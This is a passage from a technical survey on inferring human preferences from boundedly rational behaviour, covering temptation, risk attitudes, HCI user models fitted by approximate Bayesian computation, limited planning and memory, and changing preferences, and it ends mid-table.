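In Experiment 2, people saw one walk, with no earlier trips and no assurance that the walker knew what was open, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. The three explanations the model ranked highest were also the three people gave most often. In both rankings, false beliefs and plain preferences came ahead of temptation. Some people thought that Alice did not know about the nearer donut store, or that she liked the farther one better. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it explains the walk only for a narrow range of rewards, in which the cafe is better than donuts but not by much.

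In Experiment 3, 50 people watched the three episodes and said which restaurant the agent preferred. The cafe got 54 per cent, with a reported margin of 7 points. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 per cent, which is a probability rather than a share of people. If all 50 people had been 59 per cent sure of the cafe, all 50 should have picked it. The margin also includes an even split, so the result doesn't show that most people infer a preference for the cafe. It does rule out that people simply count visits, since nearly everyone would then have chosen donuts.

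The Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, reported in *AI Researcher Owain Evans* that people "spontaneously" interpret such behaviour in terms of false beliefs and time inconsistency. That is a fair description of the pilot and Experiment 2, where people wrote their own explanations. As in the maze experiments, the walkers were invented, so they had no true preferences to find. The team also didn't test whether real people discount hyperbolically when walking to lunch. Evans and colleagues said a better standard than human judgment was a priority for later work.

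### Prospect theory and robots

Most people would take $100 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. If reward is simply money, the noisy choice rule cannot reproduce this preference, because it always makes the option with the higher average payoff the more likely choice.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory changes both the rewards and the probabilities. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, so $100 is a gain to someone who expected nothing and a loss to someone who expected $200. The value of an outcome x, measured from that point, is

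v(x) = x^a for gains, and −λ(−x)^b for losses.

Exponents below 1 mean that the step from $100 to $200 feels larger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. People also act as if a probability p were

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

which, for c below 1, exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated typical values of 0.88 for a and 0.61 for c. With these, an 80 per cent chance feels like 61 per cent. The certain $100 is then worth 57.5 and the gamble 44.0.

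In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) put these values into the noisy choice rule in place of the ordinary expected reward, so that a robot could predict what people do under risk. They first asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. The driver could stop and be fined for returning the car late, or keep going and risk a $500 ticket if the light turned red. The team varied how likely the light was to turn red, how much people knew about that likelihood, and whether they had to answer within eight seconds.

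Most people stopped in every condition, which was the better choice when the light turned red 95 per cent of the time but the worse one when it turned red only 5 per cent. Both models fitted the high-risk answers equally well, but the risk-aware model fitted the low-risk answers much better. When one option was far better than the other, people chose it in 93 per cent of trials, so the bias matters mainly in close decisions.

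The comparison favours the risk-aware model because it has six adjustable parameters to the standard rule's one, and the team tested each model on the same choices it had been fitted to. Almost any model that can predict that most people will choose the worse option would have beaten the standard rule here. The result is therefore good evidence against the standard rule but weak evidence for prospect theory in particular.

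In the team's other task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stayed up, but had an 80 per cent chance of falling, so it was worth 21 points on average. Of 50 people asked online, a large majority chose the stable tower. The risk-aware model again fitted much better, but only because the team could choose parameter values other than Tversky and Kahneman's typical ones. With those, prospect theory favours the unstable tower, by 15.7 to 14.0, because it overweights the 20 per cent chance of success.

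Ten people then built towers with the real robot. They chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. A robot that used the standard rule predicted they would choose the unstable one, and it often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled less far, both by statistically significant margins. People also rated the work as more efficient, though their preference for the risk-aware robot fell just short of significance. A robot that has to stay out of someone's way only needs a model that predicts well, regardless of why its predictions are accurate.

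Reward inference requires more than prediction. Kwon and colleagues told people the rewards rather than trying to infer them. Milli proves that one human model can predict people's choices better than another yet be worse at identifying what they want, because its better predictions may come from details of behaviour unrelated to the reward.

### Is caution a mistake?

Kwon and colleagues call choosing the stable tower suboptimal. But someone who builds only one tower and takes a certain 20 points over a one-in-five chance of 105 gives up one point on average and avoids an 80% chance of getting nothing. Many people would defend that choice after thinking it over. If so, the choice reflects what the person wants, and an assistant should respect it.

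Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model a person with a reward function, which captures the task, and a separate utility function U, which captures the person's attitude to risk. The person maximises the expected value of U(total reward). If U is a straight line, the person cares only about the average total reward. If U flattens out as the total grows, the person avoids risk.

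Someone who already has €1,000 may give up a safe €50 for a chance of €150, while the same person with nothing would take the €50. Their choice depends on past earnings as well as the present state, which standard IRL models do not allow. If every action has a certain outcome, U has no effect on behaviour, so an observer can learn about it only from choices that involve chance. Even then, many versions of U usually fit the choices. Lazzati and Metelli show that watching the person in several environments narrows the range. They assume that the observer already knows the reward function, and they describe estimating the reward function and U together as harder.

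Caution and exaggerated probabilities can lead to the same choice but call for different help. Telling a driver how often the light will turn red would change her decision if she stops because she wrongly thinks it happens half the time, but not if she already knows the figure and stops because she hates tickets. Researchers have begun to combine models of risk with models of time discounting. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method that handles many kinds of discounting and risk attitude together, but it computes behaviour from preferences rather than inferring preferences from behaviour.

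### Learning from someone who is tempted

Milli gives the example of a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard but sometimes eats them anyway. A robot that treats each lapse as evidence of what the dieter wants might try to help by moving the biscuits to the kitchen table. Milli asks what kind of feedback would prevent this mistake.

Milli uses a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Each item x has a commitment utility c(x), its value to the person when nothing else is on offer, and a temptation utility t(x). At the table, the person picks the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). In advance, they value a menu A at

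U(A) = max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x),

where each maximum runs over the items on the menu. Suppose salad has c = 5 and t = 0, and cake has c = 2 and t = 4. Faced with both, the dieter eats the cake, by 6 to 5. The menu with both is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and a menu with only salad is worth 5, so the dieter picks the restaurant that serves no dessert. If the cake's temptation were 2, the dieter would eat the salad, but the menu with both would still be worth only 3, because resisting takes effort.

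Choices at the table reveal only the sum c + t. Another person might have c = 2 and t = 3 for salad, and c = 5 and t = 1 for cake. The sums are again 5 and 6, so this person makes the same choices but truly prefers cake. Milli proves that however many meals an observer records, some person with exactly the opposite commitment preferences would have made the same choices.

Questions about menus can tell the two people apart. The dieter prefers "salad only" to "both", while the cake lover prefers "cake only" to "both" and "both" to "salad only". The number of questions needed is also manageable. Ten items can form 1,023 menus, but a menu's value depends only on its most attractive item and its most tempting one, so there are at most 55 different cases. Milli gives a method that learns the full ranking of menus formed from n items using on the order of n² log n questions, or n log n for an approximate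 ranking.

This is a mathematical result with no human subjects. It assumes that people foresee their own temptation and answer without error. A naive person, who expects to order the salad anyway, might see no difference between "salad only" and "both".

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models behaviour as the product of a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, and shows that IRL can infer the wrong goals when it assumes a single rational planner. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models users of a recommender system as choosing items by a weighted mix of how enriching and how tempting they are, so their clicks are an unreliable guide to what they value.

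### The smoker who wishes to quit

All these models depend on a judgment about which of a person's conflicting preferences is the real one. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. They warn that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

Suppose a cigarette gives 10 units of pleasure now and 16 units of harm tomorrow. A smoker who discounts anything d days away by a factor of 1/(1 + d) values today's cigarette at 10 − 16/2 = 2, so she smokes it. She values tomorrow's cigarette at 10/2 − 16/3 = −0.33, so she plans to quit tomorrow. She makes the same plan every day. A second smoker does not discount at all and puts tomorrow's harm at 8. She also values today's cigarette at 2, but she has no wish to stop. Both smoke every day, so their behavior doesn't show which of them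 wants to quit. It includes nothing like the detour that revealed temptation in the donut example.

The argument that the lapse is an error starts from the first smoker's own judgment. When she considers any day but today, she thinks the cigarette is not worth it, and she regrets it after smoking it. She thinks otherwise only when she has the packet in her hand. Her plan not to smoke also takes her whole future into account, while each lapse benefits her for only a few minutes.

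On the opposing view, what people do is better evidence of their preferences than what they say. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addiction as the choice of a consistent planner who takes the future harm into account. Such a smoker can still truthfully wish she had quit, because she may want to be a non-smoker but not enough to go through withdrawal, just as someone may wish they spoke Japanese but not enough to study it. It is also unclear why the self that plans should overrule the self that smokes, since the planner does not feel the craving and may underestimate it. Hyperbolic discounting describes this conflict but gives no reason to favour either self, and Evans and colleagues side with the planner when they treat the undiscounted rewards as the true preferences.

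Of the two smokers, only the first would agree in advance to have tomorrow's cigarettes locked away. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a test of this kind, run with a bank in the Philippines. Smokers could pay their own money into an account for six months and then take a urine test. If they passed, they got the money back without interest; otherwise it went to charity. A consistent planner gains nothing from such a contract, but 11 per cent of the smokers who received the offer signed. They deposited 550 pesos on average, about a fifth of a month's income. In a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of over a third.

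This is strong evidence that some smokers are in conflict with themselves, and that for some of them the wish to quit lasts. We learn less about the 89 per cent who did not sign. Some may be content to smoke, but a naive smoker would also refuse, because she expects to quit without help. Of those who signed, 66 per cent failed. Giné and colleagues suggest that they may have overestimated their self-control, or have made a serious attempt that improved their chances later, though one could also read the failures as proof that they preferred smoking to their money. Those who failed had made fewer and smaller deposits.

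Tobacco taxes provide another test of whether smoking is an error. Higher prices hurt a smoker with consistent preferences, but may benefit one who struggles with self-control, by pushing them to smoke less. *Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2015), a study of British smokers, found some support for the view that these taxes benefit smokers. This favours the error view, provided that reported well-being is a fair measure of what people want. Ex-smokers' relief at having quit is weaker evidence, because the wish to smoke may fade with the addiction even in people who had good reason to smoke before.

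Preference reversals in the laboratory do not prove that people are giving in to temptation. Some economists attribute the reversals to poor foresight. People who can picture next month only dimly will undervalue distant rewards and revise their choices as the date approaches, even if nothing tempts them. They would have no use for a lock on their cigarettes. A smoker's preferences may also really change between morning and evening, in which case neither preference is a mistake.

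## Limited planning and memory, and the user models of HCI

People also miss their goals because they can't see, remember or work out enough. A chess player overlooks a win six moves away, and someone looking for a mislaid phone goes back to a room they have already searched. HCI researchers have studied such limits since the 1980s because they determine how quickly and accurately people can use a machine. In their user models, researchers usually assume a goal, such as printing a document, and work out what the user's eyes, hands and memory allow, whereas IRL infers the goal from the person's behaviour.

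### From processor cycles to computed behaviour

In *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (1983), Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell described the user as a set of processors and memories, which they called the Model Human Processor. According to the summary in DePaul University's *Model Human Processor*, the cognitive and motor processors each take about 70 milliseconds per cycle, and working memory holds about three chunks of information. A designer can add up the cycles to estimate how long a response takes. Once a user has seen a warning light, deciding to press a key and pressing it take one cycle each, or about 140 milliseconds in total. Pointing time follows Fitts's law (1954) and grows with log₂(distance / size + 1). This term is 3 for a button seven widths away and 4 for one fifteen widths away, so roughly doubling the distance makes pointing only slightly slower.

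These figures give the time for each step, but an analyst has to supply the steps. In GOMS, a method from the same book, the analyst breaks a goal, such as moving a paragraph, into smaller goals and actions. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023) note in *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* that this was painstaking, since analysts had to study records of people at work and write the rules by hand. Researchers later built cognitive architectures, which are programs that simulate the mind as a whole. ACT-R concentrates on memory, and EPIC on perception and movement. Both still run on rules that a researcher writes for each task.

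Computational rationality removes the need for the handwritten rules. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) ask the researcher to specify a machine with limited abilities, an environment, and a utility function that scores what happens. A computer then finds the program that scores best when it runs on that machine, and the theory predicts that people will behave as this program does. It does not assume that people carry out the search in their heads. Lewis and colleagues adapted the idea from "bounded optimality", which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined for AI in 1995, three years before Russell set out the inverse problem.

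A person's limits can change which action is best, as eye movements show. When people glance at a target, their eyes land slightly to one side of where they aimed. Keurulainen and colleagues explain that someone whose eye movements are very imprecise does best to aim short and then make a small correction, because coming back from an overshoot takes longer on average. An observer who ignored the imprecision would take the short first movement for a mistake. In this account, the person's goal and limits together explain both correct actions and errors, whereas cognitive scientists had usually explained correct actions by the goal and errors by the limits.

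Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes (2022), in *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction*, brought this work together in a general theory in which users do what is best for them within the limits of their minds and their experience of the task. One attraction is that when a menu changes, a computer can work out the user's best policy again, whereas rules written for the old menu may no longer fit. Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023), in *Towards machines that understand people*, argue that a cooperative machine needs this ability, because people change their behaviour in response to what the machine does.

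### Three ways to stop shopping

Computational rationality is easy to confuse with two older ideas about people's limitations, Simon's satisficing and resource rationality. *Rationality*, a chapter of an HCI textbook (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), describes a shopper who finds a good-looking pair of shoes for £40 on a site that sells thousands. A satisficer compares the shoes with a reference point. If she thinks similar shoes normally cost £80, she buys them at once, without working out what she might find in another ten minutes of searching.

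A resource-rational shopper weighs the value of searching further against the effort. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the next page has the same shoes for £20 less, an average saving of £5. If she would pay £3 to avoid the effort of looking at another page, she should look, and if she would pay £6, she should stop. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* models deliberation in this way, with people deciding at each step whether to gather more information or to stop thinking and act.

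In a computationally rational model, the limits are built into the shopper. She sees only a small part of the page sharply and forgets some of the shoes she has passed. The researcher computes the best way to search given those limits. The two approaches overlap, since looking around also takes time and the model can include a penalty for that time. *A Resource-Rational Principle for Modeling Visual Attention Control* (2026) uses the psychologists' term for work that draws on the HCI theory. Lewis and colleagues avoided the name "bounded rationality" because people had come to associate it with rejecting optimality altogether.

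Different models of the shopper lead to different conclusions about what she wants. If she is a satisficer, her purchase shows that £40 was good enough. If she is resource-rational and knew the odds, it shows that she would rather lose £5 than look at another page. If she has a poor memory, she may have passed a pair she liked better and forgotten it.

### A simulated user looks for "Print"

Xiuli Chen and colleagues published a computationally rational model of menu search in 2015. The menu has two groups of four items, and the items in each group are related in meaning. The simulated user searches for a target, such as "Print", which may not be in the menu. The user can look at any item, select the item it is looking at, or declare that the target is missing. Looking at an item reveals how closely its meaning matches the target.

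Each look carries a penalty equal to the time it takes. A correct answer at the end earns a large reward, and a wrong one a large penalty. The simulated user learns a search strategy from 20 million practice rounds, without being told to start at the top or to skip to the second group. It learns with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.

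These rewards favour thorough searching. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) used a similar model, with a reward of 10,000 for a correct answer, a penalty of 10,000 for wrongly giving up, and a penalty of 1 for each millisecond spent. Suppose the simulated user has checked every item but one, and a last look would take 300 milliseconds. Giving up wrongly scores 20,000 less than giving up correctly, so the last look is worth taking if there is more than a 1.5 per cent chance that the target is there.

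How the simulated user searches also depends on its abilities. The later versions of the model have four adjustable parameters:

| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| Fixation duration | How long the eyes rest on an item |
| Selection delay | The extra time needed to select an item |
| Recall probability | The chance of remembering the whole menu at the first look |
| Peripheral vision | The chance of also taking in the item above or below |

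Chen's team took most of its values from earlier research. For example, it set the fixation duration at 400 milliseconds because another study of visual search had suggested that figure.

### Working back from click times

In *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2017) estimated the parameters from people's behaviour instead. They used data from an existing experiment in which 21 paid participants searched eight-item menus as fast as they could. Eye trackers had recorded where the participants looked, but the team fitted the model only to the time each search took, because HCI researchers often have no other data.

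Bayes' rule is hard to apply to such data. A search that took 900 milliseconds could consist of three short looks or two long ones, at any of the eight items and in any order. To calculate how probable 900 milliseconds is under given parameters, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the sequences that take that long. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which scientists also use to fit models of climate and epidemics, replaces the sum with simulation:

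1. Choose a value for each parameter.
2. Train a simulated user with those values until it has learned how to search.
3. Have it carry out thousands of searches and record the times.
4. Measure how far these times are from the real ones.
5. Use the results so far to predict which other values would come closer, and start again with those.

For the fourth step, the team used the discrepancy

d = 10⁻⁶ × [ (mean_real − mean_simulated)² + |spread_real − spread_simulated| ],

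with times in milliseconds and the standard deviation as the spread. Squaring the first difference makes the average time count for much more than the spread. The real searches took 920 milliseconds on average, with a spread of 380. With the fixation duration at 400 milliseconds, the model predicted an average of 1,490 and a spread of 680, which gives a discrepancy of 0.325. With the value that ABC found, the predictions were 930 and 400, and the discrepancy falls to about 0.0001.

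The method also uses what researchers already know. The prior for the fixation duration was a bell curve centred on 300 milliseconds and cut off at 0 and 600. The posterior shows how uncertain the estimate is, which adjusting the values by hand does not.

The fifth step makes the method practical. Each new set of values requires training a new simulated user, which took about six hours, so the team couldn't try thousands of sets. The team used a statistical model to predict the discrepancy for untried values, and ran most of its simulations where the predicted discrepancy was low. Fitting a single parameter still took 20 hours on 40 processor cores.

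### What the fitted users revealed

In Study 1, the team adjusted only the fixation duration and arrived at 244 milliseconds, a figure typical of reading. Matching the average search time is weak evidence for the model, since the team had fitted the model to that average. The eye-tracking data are a better test, and the predicted fixation durations matched them more closely than before. Despite this agreement, the simulated user took about four to six times as long as real people to give up when the target was missing from the menu.

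Real people gave up after only 1.9 looks on average. They had used the same menus repeatedly, and the team guessed that they sometimes remembered the contents. Stopping that early would be rash for someone who had never seen the menu, because the target was missing in only 10 per cent of searches. After two looks at unrelated items, there is still an 87 per cent chance that it is further down (ignoring what the grouping reveals).

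In Study 2, the team added three abilities to the model one at a time, and fitted each version to the times for present and missing targets separately:

| Version | Time when missing / present (ms) | Looks when missing / present | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,500 / 770 | 6.0 / 3.1 | none |
| With a selection delay | 1,300 / 1,000 | about the same | none |
| With recall as well | 570 / 980 | 1.8 / 2.1 | 87% |
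| With peripheral vision as well | 640 / 1,000 | 2.0 / 2.2 | 69% |
| Real people | 490 / 970 | 1.9 / 2.2 | unknown |

Memory makes by far the biggest difference. The number of looks is the most persuasive evidence because the fitting used only times, but it is not a fully independent test, since the team had seen those numbers before deciding which abilities to add.

The last column shows a difficulty with estimates of this kind. When the team allowed the simulated user to see neighbouring items, the estimated chance of remembering the menu dropped from 87 to 69 per cent, although the participants' memories had not changed. The estimate dropped because peripheral vision now explained some of the very short searches that only recall could explain in the earlier version.

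For Study 3, the team chose five participants, some typical and some unusual, and estimated recall and peripheral vision for each. Recall ranged from 54 to 76 per cent and peripheral vision from 87 to 96 per cent. For most of the five, the personal model predicted at least three of four measures better than the model fitted to everyone. The exception was participant S8, who looked at 3.1 items before declaring a target missing but only 2.7 when it was there. The personal models' better predictions are encouraging but not surprising, because the team tested each model on the same searches used to fit it.

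In a 2019 reanalysis, *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues applied approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) to a model of visual search and an ACT-R model of how people acquire a skill. They found ABC more efficient and informative than older ways of fitting, and warned that poor fitting can lead researchers to reject a good model or keep a bad one.

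### Limits or wants?

In their 2017 menu study, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues call their task an inverse reinforcement learning problem and cite Ng and Russell, Ramachandran and Amir, and Ziebart's team. As far as Kangasrääsiö and colleagues knew, nobody had solved such a problem from aggregate data before. This is a clear case of HCI borrowing from machine learning, but they inferred a different part of the model. They assumed that everyone wanted to answer correctly and quickly, and inferred what people could do, whereas Ng and Russell inferred what an agent wanted from known facts about what it could do and how it behaved.

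The method would allow for both. In slides for the paper, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues list the reward for completing the task and the penalty for each wasted second among the parameters a researcher might adjust. But the two are hard to tell apart. Participant S8 may have cared more than the others about being right. The model had no parameter for that, so it could only fit the extra looks with weaker abilities, and S8 received the lowest estimates of the five for both recall and peripheral vision.

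Kangasrääsiö and Kaski then turned the approach into a general method for IRL when the observer has only a summary of each trip. Their example is a commuter who can take several routes through different scenery. If we know only how long the commute takes, can we learn what scenery the commuter likes? Suppose the motorway takes 25 minutes and the lake road 40. A commute of 40 minutes then suggests a liking for the lake. In general,

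P(summary | θ) = Σ P(summary | path) × P(path | θ),

where the sum runs over all possible paths and θ contains any unknown features of the person, including the reward function. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so for all but small problems the sum has to give way to simulation.

They tested this on simulated agents that crossed a grid with several kinds of terrain, each with its own penalty. The observer saw only where an agent started and how many steps it took to reach the centre. On grids small enough for the full calculation, the simulation-based methods recovered the penalties about as accurately. In the example they show in detail, the data determined the ratio between two penalties well but left their overall size uncertain. IRL often has this ambiguity even when the observer sees complete paths.

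In their test on real people, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski reused the menu data and again estimated abilities. They point out that the fixation duration and selection delay can count as parts of the reward function, because the simulated user is penalized for time. This is technically correct, but someone whose eyes rest longer on each item does not want anything different.

The later study also estimated a different selection delay, 50 milliseconds instead of the earlier study's 300, using the same experiment and a similar model with recall but no peripheral vision. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski report that the selection delay and recall remain uncertain. Both versions predict the time for a present target almost perfectly, but the later one makes up for the shorter delay with more eye movements, 3.1 compared with 2.2 for real people. Click times alone could not have shown that the model was reaching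 the correct total time with incorrect components.

Keurulainen and colleagues set out to estimate a user's preference along with the user's limits. In one of their tasks, a user selects a target by looking at it and pressing a key. Pressing early saves time but risks an error, so the best moment to press depends on how much the user values accuracy over speed and on how precise the user's eyes are. Measuring both times and errors helps separate these two factors, because a careful user is slow and rarely wrong, while a user with imprecise eyes may be slow and still make mistakes. To learn more from each trial, the researchers trained a program on simulated users to choose the size and distance of the next target. Because the program is trained in advance, a real user doesn't have to wait while it calculates.

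### Planners who stop part of the way

The simulated menu user learned from 20 million searches. It is reasonable to assume that people have found the best policy for a menu they open every day, but much less reasonable for a new problem. People have to plan when a problem is new, and they often stop before thinking everything through.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built limited planning into goal inference in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020). In their model, a person searches for a plan for a while, acts on the best partial plan so far, and then searches again. Suppose a man wants a jewel behind two locked doors. He has one key, and a second is in a side room that he can reach only before he goes through the first door. He opens the first door, walks through, and is stuck at the second. A perfect planner who wanted the jewel would have fetched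 the other key first, so an observer who assumes perfect planning concludes that the man wanted something else. An observer who allows for partial plans can still infer that he wanted the jewel.

To make such inferences while the person is still acting, the algorithm keeps several guesses about the goal and the plan. It extends the plans as new actions come in and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted those actions. In the team's experiments, the algorithm inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL, including from behaviour that involved backtracking or ended in failure. This is useful for an assistant, which should identify a person's goal before they get stuck.

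Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas made the amount of planning itself something to infer, in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, which first appeared in 2023. They assume that each person runs a step-by-step planning procedure and stops after k steps, where k is the person's budget. The observer does not know k, so the human model averages over it:

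P(action | R) = Σ P(k) × P(action | R, k).

The town from the first section shows how this changes an inference. From the south-west corner, the noodle bar is three steps away and the curry house is seven. Suppose half of all people look ten steps ahead and half look only five. Those who look five steps ahead don't find the curry house, so they go to the noodle bar even if they love curry. If curry lovers and noodle lovers are equally common, an observer who sees someone go to the noodle bar should put the chance that this person loves curry at one in three, while an observer who assumed perfect planning would put it at zero.

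Suppose that on another evening the same person starts two squares further east, five steps from both restaurants, and goes to the curry house. Now the observer knows that the person prefers curry, and that on the first evening they weren't looking far enough ahead to find the curry house.

The noisy choice rule could also explain why a curry lover ends up at the noodle bar, but it predicts different behaviour on later evenings. Under that rule, with β = 2 and the values used earlier, a curry lover who starts from the corner goes to the noodle bar on about 31 per cent of evenings. One who looks only five steps ahead goes there every time. The planning limit produces a systematic bias, which disappears when the search can reach the better option.

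Jacob's team tested the model on three problems: inferring where people were heading from their routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or outperformed the noisy choice rule. The estimated budgets were also related to players' skill and to the difficulty of the task, which suggests that they measure something real. Chess is a good setting for checking this because players have ratings and all want to win. But because they share the same goal, chess can't show whether the model separates what people want from how far they plan.

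### A price for departing from habit

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers a general framework that includes much of this work. A "planner" is any rule that turns parameters, such as rewards, beliefs and limits, into behaviour. An "inverse planner" takes behaviour and finds the parameters that best reproduce it. The analyst fixes some parameters in advance and estimates the others. Standard IRL fixes the limits and estimates the rewards, and the menu study did the reverse.

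Most earlier methods, according to Jarrett and colleagues, assume that the people they observe are ideal or nearly so, and infer a reward function mainly in order to imitate them. Their own interest is in describing how real decisions differ from ideal ones, for example in medicine, so that somebody can improve them. Their main example is a person who maximises

expected reward − a × (cost of deciding) − b × (cost of adjusting beliefs about the world) − c × (cost of interpreting observations).

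Each cost measures how far the person departs from a default, such as a habitual way of acting or a first impression of how the world works. The weights a, b and c set how heavily each departure is penalized. If b is large, for instance, the person mostly keeps their initial beliefs about what their actions will do. When those beliefs are wrong, the person's plans will be wrong too.

Maximum entropy IRL is the special case that keeps only the first of these costs. This gives the noisy choice rule another interpretation, as a compromise between reward and mental effort. Take two options worth 1 and 0, let the default be a coin toss, and measure the cost of deciding by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the coin toss. With a = 0.5, the results are:

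| How often the person picks the better option | Average reward | Cost of deciding | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The best probability is 88 per cent, which is what the noisy choice rule gives for β = 2. In general β equals 1/a, so a person who finds it harder to depart from the default has a lower β. On this view, avoiding the errors would take more effort than it is worth.

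The framework usefully makes an analyst's assumptions explicit, but it doesn't justify them. A reward function and a set of weights can fit someone's behaviour well even if the person doesn't think in anything like this way. Jarrett and colleagues describe their result as a projection, meaning the closest match among the kinds of behaviour that the chosen parameters can produce. A different choice of parameters would give a different description of the same person.

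### Helping people who put things off or forget

An assistant that knows why someone is failing can choose a better remedy. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, model patients who skip their physiotherapy as perfect planners who may have a very low discount factor or find the exercises very unpleasant. Suppose one more session would bring a recovery worth 10. A patient with a discount factor of 0.1 who rates the session's unpleasantness at 2 stays at home, because going is worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to them. Going is also worth −1 to a patient with a discount factor of 0.9 who rates the unpleasantness at 10 (0.9 × 10 − 10), so they stay at home too.

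An app could ask patients to imagine their recovery vividly, which may lead them to give the future more weight. If this raised the impatient patient's discount factor to 0.5, that patient would value the session at 3 and go. The other patient already takes the future into account, and would need easier exercises or a reward for doing them. Nofshin's team therefore has the assistant learn each patient's parameters. It has to learn them within tens or hundreds of interactions, because patients who get unhelpful messages may stop using the app.

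Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) note in *More Than Irrational* that computationally rational models have rarely included limited memory, except in specific applications such as typing on a touchscreen. They model a person who acts sensibly on what they remember, but whose memories change or disappear. Someone looking for a mislaid phone might check several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it. An observer who assumed this person had a perfect memory would have to explain the search some other way.

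The test task is a T-shaped maze. The simulated user starts in a corridor, and a small room at the bottom contains an object such as a ball. Each of the two arms at the top also displays an object, and the user has to go to the arm whose object matches the one in the room. The user sees only the adjacent squares, so it has to remember the object on the way up. At every step, it forgets each stored sighting with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 22 per cent. If the user made three sightings at about the same time, at least one would survive 52 per cent of the time.

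Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for different values of θ. A user with a perfect memory steps down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, the user stays near the object to see it several times. At 0.7, the user sometimes forgets on the way up and goes back to check. At 1, looking is pointless, so the user skips the room and picks an arm at random. Standard IRL might infer from the lingering at 0.4 that the user likes the room, and from the random choice at 1 that the user is indifferent between the arms.

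To estimate θ, the algorithm considers many possible values and, for each value, many guesses about what the user currently remembers. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. Zhu and colleagues drew the true θ from eleven values between 0 and 1 and repeated the test with five random seeds. After 100 steps, the average error was 0.009. It had fallen by 90 per cent after 45 steps, with most of the improvement in the first 20 to 30, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the algorithm took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because users with either value often make the same moves.

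They then trained an assistant that knew where the goal was but not how forgetful the user was. It could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users with θ up to 0.3 mostly alone. It gave users with θ between 0.4 and 0.8 many more reminders and recommendations, often just before the turn at the top. It relied more on recommending moves when θ was 0.9 or higher, since the user would probably forget a reminder immediately.

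The users were all simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the algorithm assumed. The algorithm also knew the maze and the users' reward function, so the tiny error shows that the method can find θ when everything else in the model is right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users, and that both the user and the algorithm know how the maze works.

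The simulated users also know how forgetful they are. They linger or go back because they have learned a policy that suits their own memory, much as the sophisticated agent in the previous section avoids the donut store because it foresees the temptation. A naive user, who did not expect to forget, would glance at the ball, walk to the top and only then find that they had forgotten it. Until then they would look like someone with a perfect memory, and an assistant trained on the simulated users might remind them too late. Real people who know that they forget can also do things the maze did not allow, such as writing down "ball".

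## Preferences that change or differ between people

The models of forgetting, inattention and temptation all describe one person with one fixed reward function. In them, even the smoker who smokes today and plans to quit tomorrow has the same rewards on both days. But people's tastes also change, and many records of behavior combine the choices of several people.

Suppose a food-delivery account shows twenty orders, ten of curry and ten of noodles. A model with one fixed reward function will conclude that the customer likes both equally. At least four other explanations fit the same totals:

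| What is happening | What the record looks like | Statistical form |
|---|---|---|
| Two flatmates with opposite tastes share the account | Each dish goes with one name | Mixture: each person has one of several reward functions |
| One customer switches between two goals | Runs of curry, then runs of noodles | Hidden state: an unseen variable selects the reward function and occasionally changes |
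| One customer is slowly tiring of curry | Curry becomes gradually rarer | Time-varying weights on a few fixed reward functions |
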